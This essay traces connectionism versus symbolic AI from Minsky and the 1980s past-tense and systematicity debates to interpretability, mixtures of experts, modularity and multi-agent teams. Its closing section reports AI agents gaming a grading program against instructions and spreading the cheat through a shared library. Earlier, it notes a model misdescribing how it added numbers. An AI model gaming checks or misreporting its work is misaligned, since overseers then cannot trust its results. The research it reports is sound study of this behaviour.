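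In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used transcoders to trace how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. Minsky had said that nobody could take a piece out of such a system and put another in its place, but the researchers did so here. They reported that the method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

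Lindsey and colleagues are outside observers, whereas Minsky was mainly concerned with whether other parts of the same mind could find out the reasons for an answer. Another of their examples suggests that his concern was justified. The model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of its last digit, but when they asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

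Minsky's prediction about size has failed for the networks people have actually built, because they have become wide enough to keep most features apart while only a few are active. He was right that sharing units has drawbacks, since languages still compete for capacity even in models where the effect is small. The opacity he complained of has become a practical problem that researchers can partly solve. He also expected this opacity to stop networks from learning to reason, but language models learned to prove difficult theorems while most of their features were still unidentified.

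## Can networks without built-in rules handle structured thought?

In 1988, a network that could prove theorems would have surprised connectionism's critics, who argued that only symbols and rules can explain the structure of language and thought. For example, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" use the same words but mean different things. The dispute began with the past tense, which English speakers can form for any verb, including one they have never heard before.

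### The past tense model of 1986

In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland tried to show that a network could behave as if it followed a rule without containing one, by reproducing a pattern in children's speech. Children first use a few common past tenses correctly, such as "came" and "went". Later they add "-ed" to invented verbs but also start saying "comed" and "goed", which linguists took as evidence that they had learned a rule. Eventually they get the exceptions right again.

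The network has 460 input units for the sound of a verb's stem and 460 output units for the sound of its past tense. Every input unit connects directly to every output unit, with no hidden units. Because the units have no order, Rumelhart and McClelland split each word into overlapping triples of sounds. "Came" becomes start-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-end. One unit per triple would have required over 42,000 input units, so each unit responds to a triple of phonetic features, such as a vowel between two consonants of a certain kind. The network learns by the perceptron rule.

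A much smaller network in the same chapter, with eight input and eight output units, shows how a rule and an exception can share weights. Each input pattern turns on one of units 1 to 3, one of units 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The output should repeat the first two and swap 7 and 8, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. The only exception is 1-4-7, which stays the same. The network was first trained on the exception and one regular pattern, and got each output unit right about 90 percent of the time. It was then trained on all 18 patterns. After 10 rounds it was wrongly swapping 7 for 8 in the exception too, because the 17 regular patterns had pushed the weights towards swapping. After 500 rounds, the weights from units 1 and 4 had changed enough for it to get nearly everything right.

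The full model behaved similarly. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained it on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, for 10 rounds. They then added 410 less common verbs, most of them regular, and continued for 190 rounds. For about the first 20 of those 190 rounds, the network favoured forms like "comed" over the correct forms of the common irregular verbs, and then it recovered.

They also tested it on 86 verbs that were not in its training data. It produced "wept" for "weep", and both "clinged" and "clung" for "cling". For 48 of the 72 regular verbs, the correct form was its only strong response. Some of its other responses were very odd, such as "typted" for "type" and "membled" for "mail".

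### Pinker and Prince's objections

The linguists Steven Pinker and Alan Prince praised the model for being explicit enough to test. Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), then argued that it was wrong about both English and children. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, review many of their objections:

- The triples lose information. In the Australian language Oykangand, "algal" means "straight" and "algalgal" means "ramrod straight", but both words contain exactly the same triples.
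- Verbs that sound the same can have different past tenses, such as "ring" and "wring", and the network receives only the sound.
- The network could easily learn to reverse every word, turning "brag" into "garb", although no human language has such a rule.
- Its childlike errors came from the sudden change in its training. The proportion of regular verbs that children hear stays about the same.
- By Pinker and Prince's estimate, it preferred the correct past tense for only about 67 percent of verbs.

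Another objection was that a network that only learns past tenses cannot apply what it has learned about pronunciation to other endings. In linguists' account, one rule adds the past tense ending and a separate pronunciation rule adjusts its sound. The pronunciation rule also explains why the "-s" in "walks" sounds different from the one in "begs".

Pinker and Prince distinguished three views of how networks might relate to rules. In eliminative connectionism, networks replace rules as the explanation of thought. In implementational connectionism, networks are only the hardware on which the rules run. In a revisionist position between these two, studying networks leads to a theory that still has symbols, but different ones from those linguists would otherwise have proposed. Rumelhart and McClelland's conclusions were eliminative, and Pinker and Prince rejected them.

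In an online discussion that September, Prince and Pinker (1988) argued that connectionists could defend either specific networks that make testable predictions or a class of universal devices that explain nothing without the rules they implement, but not both at once. In another message, they said they had never claimed that networks could not, in principle, learn the past tense. They were asking how people learn it, so a more accurate network would not by itself prove them wrong.

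### Better networks, and how well they match people

Kirov and Cotterell used a kind of network designed for translation. One part reads the sounds of the stem in order, and another writes the past tense one sound at a time, using attention to refer back to the stem. This removes the need for triples. They used 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular, and kept a tenth for the final test.

The network got 98.9 percent of the regular test verbs right and 28.6 percent of the irregular ones. The low score on irregular verbs is reasonable, since someone who has never heard "threw" would probably say "throwed", as the network did. It also learned 97.6 percent of the irregular verbs in its training set. A program that learns explicit rules got every regular verb right and every irregular one wrong, including those it had trained on. When Kirov and Cotterell trained a single network on four verb forms,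 it learned faster, which suggests that it shared what it learned about pronunciation across the forms. It could not distinguish verbs that sound the same, and it did not show the overall dip in accuracy seen in children, although individual verbs switched between right and wrong.

Kirov and Cotterell also reported that their network matched people's past tenses for invented verbs slightly better than the rule-based program did. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, found that this result depended on the network's random starting weights. Across repeated training runs, the network's correlation with people's choices of regular forms varied from 0.15 to 0.56. Treating 50 trained networks as 50 people did not solve the problem, and the rule-based program matched people best on six of eight measures. The networks correlated best with people after 10 passes through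 the data, when they got only 6.5 percent of real irregular verbs right.

English is also an easy case, because its regular ending is by far the most common. German has several plural endings, and none covers most nouns. *Inflecting when there's no majority* (2020) reports that a similar network extended the most frequent plural to new nouns but did not extend rarer endings the way German speakers do.

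Some evidence favours the connectionist side. Children learn the past tense gradually, and McClelland and Patterson point out that the use of the regular past tense depends on a verb's sound and meaning, which a uniform rule should ignore. The rule-based program that matched people best also differs greatly from Pinker and Prince's single rule for regular verbs. It contains many narrow rules and weights each by how often it has worked, so it treats some regular verbs as more regular than others. Seidenberg and Plaut think it is unclear who won the debate, but note that the study of language has adopted the model's emphasis on statistical learning. Later networks did much more to answer the complaint about accuracy than to show whether people learn in the same way.

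### The argument from systematicity

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a more general argument, also in 1988. It concerns systematicity, the fact that whoever can think one thought can think its rearrangements. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
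2. A symbol system explains this, because both thoughts consist of the same symbols combined by the same rule.
3. A network without structured symbols could have a pattern for one thought and none for the other, so being a network does not explain systematicity.
4. If someone designs a network so that it must be systematic, its patterns will have parts that it combines by rule, and it will be an implementation of a symbol system.
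5. Therefore connectionism either fails to explain systematicity or only describes the machinery on which a symbolic mind runs.

The third premise also applies to symbol systems. A programmer can write a grammar in which "John" may only be the subject of a sentence, and that program could represent "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John." To explain systematicity, a symbolic theory must also assume that the mind's rules are general. A connectionist can make a similar assumption about what a network has learned.

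The fourth premise is that implementation is a minor matter. Rumelhart and McClelland had already compared symbolic theories to Newton's mechanics, which suggests a reply: if the rules are only approximately true of the network, psychologists need to study the network itself to explain deviations from the rules.

### Roles and fillers in one pattern

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, similarly proposes that each symbol corresponds to the activities of many units, which interact by numerical calculation. Rules describe the overall result only approximately, because the units satisfy many soft constraints instead of following hard rules.

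In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed using the tensor product to represent structure in a network. The parts in a sentence, such as the lover and the loved, are roles, and the people who occupy them are fillers. Each role and each filler has its own vector. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. It then adds up the bindings.

For example:

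- John = (1, 2) and Mary = (3, 1)
- lover = (0.6, 0.8) and loved = (0.8, −0.6)

The products need four units:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |
| Mary as loved | 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 | 3 × −0.6 = −1.8 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 1 × −0.6 = −0.6 |
| John loves Mary (sum) | 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mary loves John | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 | −0.4 |

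To find out who the lover is in the third row, the network multiplies the pattern by the lover vector:

- first entry: 3 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 1
- second entry: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2

The result is (1, 2), the vector for John. The same calculation with the loved vector gives (3, 1), the vector for Mary. The answers are exact because the two role vectors are at right angles and have length 1. A network that can bind any filler to any role can represent both sentences, although no unit stands for John, Mary or either role.

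Hinton and colleagues' solution for chimpanzees and onions gave each role its own group of units, which is a special case of the tensor product with the role vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The main drawback of tensor products is their size. With 1,000 entries per filler and 100 per role, a binding takes 100,000 units, and putting one sentence inside another multiplies that by 100 again.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that when a symbol system represents "John loves Mary", the symbol for John is actually present and can have effects. The pattern (3, −1, 2, 1) does not contain (1, 2) in that way. But the network can extract the pattern for John with one layer of weights and use it in the next step, so it is hard to see what the full pattern lacks. Their stronger objection is that a network can use tensor products but doesn't have to, which leaves unexplained why a mind would have them.

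### Tests with new combinations

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested systematicity in 2018. They created about 20,000 commands such as "walk left twice" and trained networks to translate them into sequences of actions. Networks trained on a random 80 percent of the commands got over 99 percent of the rest right. In a harder test, the networks saw "jump" only by itself during training, but saw other verbs in many combinations. Even the best network then got only about 1 percent of commands like "jump twice" right. In another test, the commands required longer action sequences than any in training, and the best score was about 20 percent.

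These results supported Fodor and Pylyshyn, since networks that had learned "walk twice" and "jump" could not combine them. Five years later, Lake and Baroni showed that a standard transformer could learn to make such combinations with different training. They trained it on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own invented language. In one language, "dax" might mean a red circle and "dax fep" three red circles. In each task, the transformer received a few examples and had to interpret new phrases. Because the meanings changed from task to task, remembering them did not help.

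Lake and Baroni compared the transformer with 25 people who learned one of these languages from 14 examples. The people interpreted 81 percent of new instructions correctly, and the transformer 82 percent. It also made similar mistakes, partly because its training included answers with typical human errors. With the same kind of training, it got more than 99 percent of the "jump" commands right, but it failed completely on sequences longer than those it had practised.

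The transformer had no built-in rules for combining words, so a network can be systematic in this way without them. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that the transformer's training made it systematic, not its architecture. It was trained on 100,000 tasks in invented languages, and no one has shown that children's experience makes similar demands on them. If it does, training would still be an explanation of human systematicity.

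Some newer experiments still find a difference between networks and people. Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, taught people and language models an invented verb, "blorked", in active sentences only, then tested them on passive ones such as "The … has always been blorked by the …". In one experiment, white things blorked red things, a pattern that fits no English verb. People handled the passive about as well as the active, but all the language models did much worse. The models succeeded only when the verb could have a familiar meaning, for example when people blorked drinks.

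The models had at most 2.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. They also learned the verb through further training, whereas a large model can learn a new word from its prompt. The results are good evidence that these models tie grammar closely to meaning, but weak evidence about the best current models.

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when a language model had to make a noun from the invented adjective "friquish", it chose "friquishness", apparently by analogy with similar words such as "selfish" and not by a general rule. Rumelhart and McClelland's model also generalised by similarity. The review suggests that this reliance on analogy may be why language models need so much more text than children do. For most words, analogies and rules give the same answer, so a model can use language very well without the rules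 linguists would write down. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) argues that if such a model does not conform to a particular theory of syntax, the theory may be at fault.

### Symbol-like steps inside language models

In 2025 Yukang Yang, Taylor Webb and colleagues looked for something like symbols inside language models. They gave a model short sequences of meaningless syllables that followed a pattern such as ABA, in which the third item repeats the first, or ABB. The model then had to complete a sequence of new syllables that followed the same pattern. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 did so with about 95 percent accuracy after two examples.

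Yang and colleagues identified three stages, each carried out by a different group of attention calculations:

1. In the early layers, an item draws information from earlier copies of itself. It takes in their position in the sequence more than their identity, so "dax lug dax" becomes something like "first, second, first".
2. In the middle layers, the model uses the pattern in the examples to predict that the next item should be "first".
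3. In later layers, it looks up which syllable was first in the current sequence and produces it.

To test this, they copied the results of these calculations from an ABA prompt into an ABB prompt, and the model's answer changed as they had predicted. They found evidence of similar stages in 13 models from four families.

"First" works here like a variable in algebra, because any syllable can take its place. The model developed this variable while learning to predict text, without anyone programming it. Fodor and Pylyshyn might call this an implementation of a symbol system, but it fits Pinker and Prince's revisionist position better, since the symbols are patterns that the network learned, and researchers had to examine the network to find out how they work. The tasks were very simple, and the results do not show that models use the same mechanism in long arguments.

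### Written reasoning and recursion

Minsky expected large uniform networks to be poor at tasks that require many steps. He also thought they would need a separate memory for recursion, as when a child has to move a blue block before picking up a red one.

A transformer that must answer immediately has a related limitation, because its fixed number of layers allows only a fixed number of successive steps. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that, under a standard assumption in the theory of computation, no such transformer can follow every series of swaps among five cups, however long.

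Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit, because later steps can use the results of earlier ones. The text acts as a working memory, and the number of successive steps grows with its length. A model with 80 layers that writes 1,000 words or parts of words goes through 80,000 layers in total, because it uses all 80 for each one. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with enough written steps can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

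In Minsky's example, the model might write that the goal is to get the red block, that the blue one is on top of it, and that the first step is to move the blue one. "Blue" does not overwrite "red", because both words remain in the text. Once the blue block is out of the way, attention can retrieve the earlier goal.

Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed in 2022 that such steps are useful in practice. They gave a model with 540 billion parameters eight example school mathematics problems, either with answers only or with written reasoning as well. The reasoning raised its score on new problems from 18 to 57 percent. Companies have since used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, rewarding them for correct answers.

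Networks can still fail at long recursive tasks such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the others on top of it, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple found that reasoning models could solve small towers but almost always failed at ten disks, which take 1,023 moves. Small errors could account for much of this. With 99.9 percent accuracy on each move, the chance of completing all 1,023 correctly is only about 36 percent.

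Later that year, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. They gave a language model the strategy, asked it for one move at a time, and accepted a move only when it had a clear lead in repeated votes. An ordinary program kept track of the disks. Minsky was right that recursion needs a separate memory, but the text or a simple program can provide it.

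### Proofs that a computer checks

Proofs are a much harder test of structured thought, because a single invalid step can ruin a long argument. By January 2026, the program AxiomProver had solved 8 of 12 problems in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, according to the timeline on the website of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that the company wrote out its results fully in Lean.

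The Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The hypothesis is that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on one line, which gives the best possible bound on how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that Alpöge and Claude's proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with a four-page note but no paper.

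According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the certification rests on four findings:

- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same result.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly this statement.
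- Several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one, assuming standard set theory.

A proof checker is a purely symbolic program that applies fixed rules to explicit symbols. It lets people trust a proof without trusting the network that wrote it. This matters for long proofs because even if each of 17 million lines had only a one-in-a-million chance of containing a mistake, the chance that none did would be about 1 in 24 million (e⁻¹⁷). A model can also run the checker while working, correct the steps the checker rejects and try again.

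The checker cannot choose a promising approach, because too many valid steps are available at each point. Alpöge and Claude chose the approach. The checker also does not make a proof understandable, and the Lean and Mathlib communities are looking to mathematicians to explain the new ideas.

Rumelhart, Smolensky, McClelland and Hinton proposed a similar division of labour in another chapter of the 1986 PDP volumes. They argued that people do formal reasoning largely by working on symbols outside their heads. Few people can multiply 343 by 822 mentally, but most can do it on paper, where each step only requires recognising a familiar pattern and writing down the result. A language model that writes out its reasoning does much the same, and when it writes a proof in Lean, the software also rejects invalid steps.

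The results for machines are strong evidence against the view that structured thought requires built-in rules. Claude's network learned to write proofs that obey strict rules, and checking only confirmed that they were valid. But the most reliable systems combine a network with a symbolic checker, so Minsky was right to want both, although he expected the symbolic part to be inside the mind. The critics' 1988 arguments were about people, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not show how children learn irregular past tenses such as "went".

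## Are modules designed, learned or unnecessary?

A language model that writes proofs and a checker that tests them are separate modules, and people designed them separately. Researchers use the word "modular" for three different things:

- parts that people design separately, such as Brooks's layers of behaviour or the planner and controller of a humanoid robot
- parts of one network that take on different jobs during training
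- whole models that work together as a team

Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others, because a network without designed parts may still divide up its work, and a team of models may consist of identical members.

### Experts that compete

The most widely used modular network, the mixture of experts, came from connectionists. Robert Jacobs and Hinton first presented the idea at a connectionist summer school in Pittsburgh in 1988, the year Minsky predicted growing interference. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues raise a similar worry that training one network on several subtasks with back-propagation will generally cause strong interference, making it learn slowly and generalise badly. They instead use several small networks, called experts, and a gating network that gives each expert a probability of being selected for each input.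 An error then mainly changes the weights of the experts that handled that input.

Experts do not necessarily specialise, however. Earlier versions blended the experts' outputs oᵢ and compared the blend with the desired output d:

E = (d − Σᵢ pᵢoᵢ)²

Jacobs and colleagues instead took the average of the experts' separate errors:

E = Σᵢ pᵢ(d − oᵢ)²

Suppose that the desired output is 1 and that two experts, each with a probability of 0.5, produce 0 and 2. The blend is exactly 1, so the first formula gives an error of 0 and neither expert changes, although both are wrong. The second gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, so each expert has to improve by itself. The gating network also learns to favour any expert whose error is below the average. (For their experiments, they used a variant that trains the best-fitting expert fastest.)

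The test was to recognise four vowels spoken by 75 men, women and children. The vowels form two pairs that are easy to confuse, and each expert could only separate vowels with one straight line. Mixtures of 4 and 8 experts needed about 1,100 passes through the training data on average, while ordinary networks of similar size needed 2,209 and 2,435. In one run, a single expert learned to separate one pair of vowels and two others shared the second pair. But all the systems recognised 90 percent of the vowels from new speakers, so specialisation sped up learning but didn't improve accuracy.

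In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton found better generalisation on many variations of a more complex vowel task. The way the experts divided the task depended strongly on what information the gating network received, so the designer influences the division even when it is learned.

### Running 4 experts out of 100

In a transformer with a mixture of experts, many separate hidden layers, called experts, replace the single one that follows attention. In 2017 Noam Shazeer, Hinton and colleagues at Google showed that a language network with thousands of experts could still be practical, because it uses only a few of them for each token.

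Suppose that a layer has 100 experts and runs 4. For a token with vector x, the calculation has four steps:

1. The router, which is the modern gating network, multiplies x by a learned vector rᵢ for each expert to get a score: sᵢ = rᵢ · x.
2. It keeps the four highest scores. Say these are 3 for expert 17, 2 for experts 42 and 58, and 1 for expert 91.
3. It turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, using gᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ), where the sum covers only the chosen experts. The weights are about 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07.
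4. The four experts process x, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs: y = Σᵢ gᵢEᵢ(x). The other 96 do not run.

Suppose a layer has 100 experts with a billion parameters each and uses four of them for each token. It stores 100 billion parameters but uses only 4 billion for any one token. There are 3,921,225 possible sets of four experts, so the choice of experts is a kind of distributed representation.

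The router tends to use only a few of the experts. An expert that does well early gets more tokens and therefore more training, which makes the router choose it even more often. In the vowel experiments, the gating network ended up using only two or three experts in every run. That was harmless on a small task, but in a large model it would leave most of the parameters unused.

Developers therefore add a penalty for uneven use. A common version, which William Fedus and colleagues at Google used in 2021, is proportional to:

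N Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of the work that goes to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. If all 100 experts are used equally, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is 0.01 and the result is 100 × 100 × 0.01² = 1. If four experts split all the work equally, the result is 100 × 4 × 0.25² = 25. The Chinese company DeepSeek mostly relies on a different method, which slightly raises the scores of underused experts and lowers the scores of overloaded ones.

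OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is close to the example, and several other openly available models use more experts:

| Model | Year | Experts per layer | Chosen per token | Total parameters | Used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 256 | 8 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 128 | 8 | 235 billion | 22 billion |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | 128 | 4 | 117 billion | 5 billion |
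| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | 384 | 8 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |

DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.5 also have one expert per layer that runs for every token. Companies chose this design mainly to save computation, although the original motive was to reduce interference.

### What the experts specialise in

A model's experts often divide text by form or grammar rather than by subjects such as law or chemistry. In 2022 Barret Zoph and colleagues at Google found experts that mostly received punctuation, articles, verbs or numbers. The experts in their multilingual model did not specialize by language, although the team had expected them to. In 2024 the French company Mistral found no obvious division by topic in its model Mixtral, which sent papers on biology and philosophy to much the same experts. The clearer patterns involved form, such as the spaces that indent lines of computer code.

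The balancing penalty may be part of the reason. Developers often calculated it over a few texts at a time, so if those texts were all about law, the router had to spread legal words over all the experts. In 2025 Zihan Qiu and colleagues at Alibaba calculated it over a much larger and more varied set of texts. The experts then specialised more by subject, and the model performed better. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues had also found more specialisation by subject in their model OLMoE than in Mixtral. So some models lack human categories partly because of how people trained them.

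The weighted sum may also matter. Because the layer blends the outputs of several experts, each can learn to correct the others instead of doing a whole job alone. Jacobs and colleagues had changed their error formula to prevent experts from correcting each other in this way.

Designers can also decide what each module does. In 2026, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues trained a model whose experts correspond to systems in the human brain, such as those for language and social reasoning. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports that this preserved the model's reasoning ability and made it easier to interpret and steer. A model can therefore perform well with modules based on human categories, even if training does not always find those categories.

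### Do ordinary networks form modules?

A network without experts might still divide into modules during training. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested this by freezing a trained network's weights and learning a mask for each task. A mask switches individual weights on or off, and its training favors keeping as few weights as the task needs. Comparing the masks for two tasks shows how many weights the tasks share.

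One study tested whether a network uses different weights for different jobs and whether it reuses the same weights when a job comes up again. The networks usually used different weights for different jobs, but they usually didn't reuse weights when a job was repeated. For example, one network had to add two pairs of numbers that arrived at separate inputs. It learned addition twice, with largely separate weights, although it could have learned it once and used it for both pairs.

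This limits what learned modules can do. Separate weights protect one job from changes to another, but in Minsky's theory, and in ordinary programming, much of a module's value is that other parts can use it when needed. Csordás and colleagues linked the lack of reuse to networks' failures on new combinations of familiar commands. But they studied fairly small networks, and a transformer has one kind of reuse built in because it applies the same weights at every position.

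### Units for language

Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas by comparing brain activity when people read sentences with activity when they read lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same test to 18 language models. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 lists of made-up words, each 12 words long, and looked for the units whose activations differed most reliably between the two. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters has 131,072 units (32 layers with 4,096 outputs each), so the most selective 1 percent are about 1,300 units.

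AlKhamissi and colleagues then switched these units off in ten of the models. Given the prompt "The quick brown fox", all the intact models continued "jumped over the lazy dog". After losing the selective 1 percent, Mistral 7B produced little but repetitions of "fool", and the other models shown were also incoherent. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen units did almost no damage. Losing even 0.125 percent of the units, about 160 in Llama, sharply lowered performance on tests of grammar and language understanding.

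The units clearly matter, but they may not form a module for language. A model receives every task as text, so if it loses its ability to read, we can't test whether it still reasons well. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge this. Random units are also a weak control. Mingjie Sun and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models have a few enormous activations, and that setting a handful of them to zero can ruin a model's performance in general. If the selective units include some of these, part of the damage has little to do with language in particular.

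The same method worked less well for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for reasoning units by comparing hard and easy arithmetic, and for social units by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Switching off the units had the expected effect in only three of ten models for reasoning and four for social understanding. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) had even less success on 16 models with up to 90 billion parameters. A unit can respond strongly to a kind of problem without contributing much to the solution. In this study, switching off the least active units sometimes did more damage than switching off the units the method selected, and the mathematical units often mattered more for social tasks than the social units did.

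### Neurons that affect the answer

Han and colleagues therefore searched for neurons by their effect on the answer. They used 46 tasks in four domains (language and formal, physical and social reasoning) and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each problem came in two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron in the hidden layers, they multiplied the difference in its activation between the two versions by the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes with that activation. For example, if the activation is 2.0 in one version and 0.5 in the other, and the rate is 0.4, the neuron's estimated contribution is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

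They then compared the top 0.1 percent of neurons for each task. These sets overlapped by an average of 12.9 percent for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for two tasks in different domains. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone nearly recovered the four domains.

To check that the neurons really had this effect, Han and colleagues gave the top neurons for one task the activations from the other version of each problem, and measured how much accuracy fell on the remaining tasks:

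| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Disrupting the language neurons mostly caused grammatical mistakes and left the reasoning intact. This is much better evidence for separate systems than AlKhamissi and colleagues had, because the models could still do the other tasks. The averages, 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 points across domains, exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Formal reasoning has 20 of the 46 tasks and so makes up about two thirds of the within-domain pairs. Some of those tasks also repeat the same arithmetic in digits and in words.

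These neurons meet only part of the usual definition of a module. They have specialized functions, but nothing suggests that information flow between the groups is limited. The neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers, where they read from and add to the same vectors. The 3.0 percent overlap between domains is also high, since two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.1 percent at most.

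Han and colleagues suggest that interference causes the specialisation. Predicting the end of a detective novel may require logic, physics and an understanding of motives at the same time, and these are less likely to interfere with each other if they use different neurons. Separate neurons also let a model learn about one domain without overwriting another. This is Minsky's argument for insulation, except that here the network develops the separation without anyone designing it. The study supports the explanation only indirectly, because it examined trained models and did not vary the amount of interference during training. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019 that could not do the reasoning tasks, showed a division between language and the rest but not among the three kinds of reasoning. This is consistent with the finer division coming with ability, but it does not show which causes the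 other.

So nobody has to design the modules in networks of this kind. No one yet knows whether a network could reason equally well with all its abilities spread evenly over the same neurons, because no one has trained a capable model that way for comparison.

### Teams of models as a society of mind

Researchers have revived the name of Minsky's theory for teams of AI agents. In 2023 Mingchen Zhuge, Schmidhuber and colleagues built "natural language-based societies of mind" with up to 129 members, and credited Minsky as an inspiration. The members included language models and models specialised in images, which exchanged questions and answers in ordinary language to do tasks such as describing a picture. Some societies had a leader that made the decisions, while others were more democratic. Adding a member was easy because it only had to use the common language.

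Many later teams gave up even this much variety. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 copies of Claude that wrote a 100,000-line compiler for about $20,000. A much larger team worked on Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented the first complete proof that a computer could check, which took 11 days and 13 million lines of Lean. Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how 1,000 agents reproduced the result in 28.7 hours, with a proof one seventh as long.

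One of the 1,000 agents was the lead and the rest were helpers. The prompt contained only two instructions on how to organise: the lead should divide up the work, and the helpers should expect assignments. Each agent had its own isolated computer, but they all shared a database, where they claimed tasks and left notes, and a store of finished work that a program checked. The team also started with 47 proved results from the earlier project and a list of 60 statements to prove, so its greater speed cannot be credited to organisation alone.

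The lead resembles one of Minsky's managers, and the database resembles the shared store of a blackboard system. The agents in the Fermat team were all copies of the same model, so they could understand each other's entries, unlike the specialists in a blackboard system. Sharing one model is also their biggest difference from the agents in Minsky's society. Singh warned against picturing that society as a human community, because people are general-purpose and Minsky's agents are not. A language model is closer to a person in this respect, so each member of the Fermat team could have attempted any of the tasks.

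Such a team shows that dividing up work is useful even when the workers are identical. It only weakly supports Minsky's claim that intelligence arises from unintelligent parts, because every member is already intelligent. If intelligence arises that way in today's systems, it does so inside a single model.

Minsky's idea that agencies use each other only for their effects carries over to multiagent systems. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools, with well-defined requests and results, but still struggle when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

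### Cheating and insulation

A common language lets mistakes spread as easily as discoveries. In 2026 Google DeepMind gave 100 agents a shared library and 71 open mathematical problems. According to the company's account, quoted in Import AI (2026), the agents had correctly solved 37 problems after 57 minutes, when one of them found a way to trick the grading program. The trick spread through the library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to pass the other 34. Constantin (2026) writes in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that 14 percent of the agents cheated although they had been told not to, and about a quarter reported the cheating.

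*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test or report the fault. Passing the test required cheating, which the instructions forbade. In one experiment, 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's code, 94 percent cheated after seeing a cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

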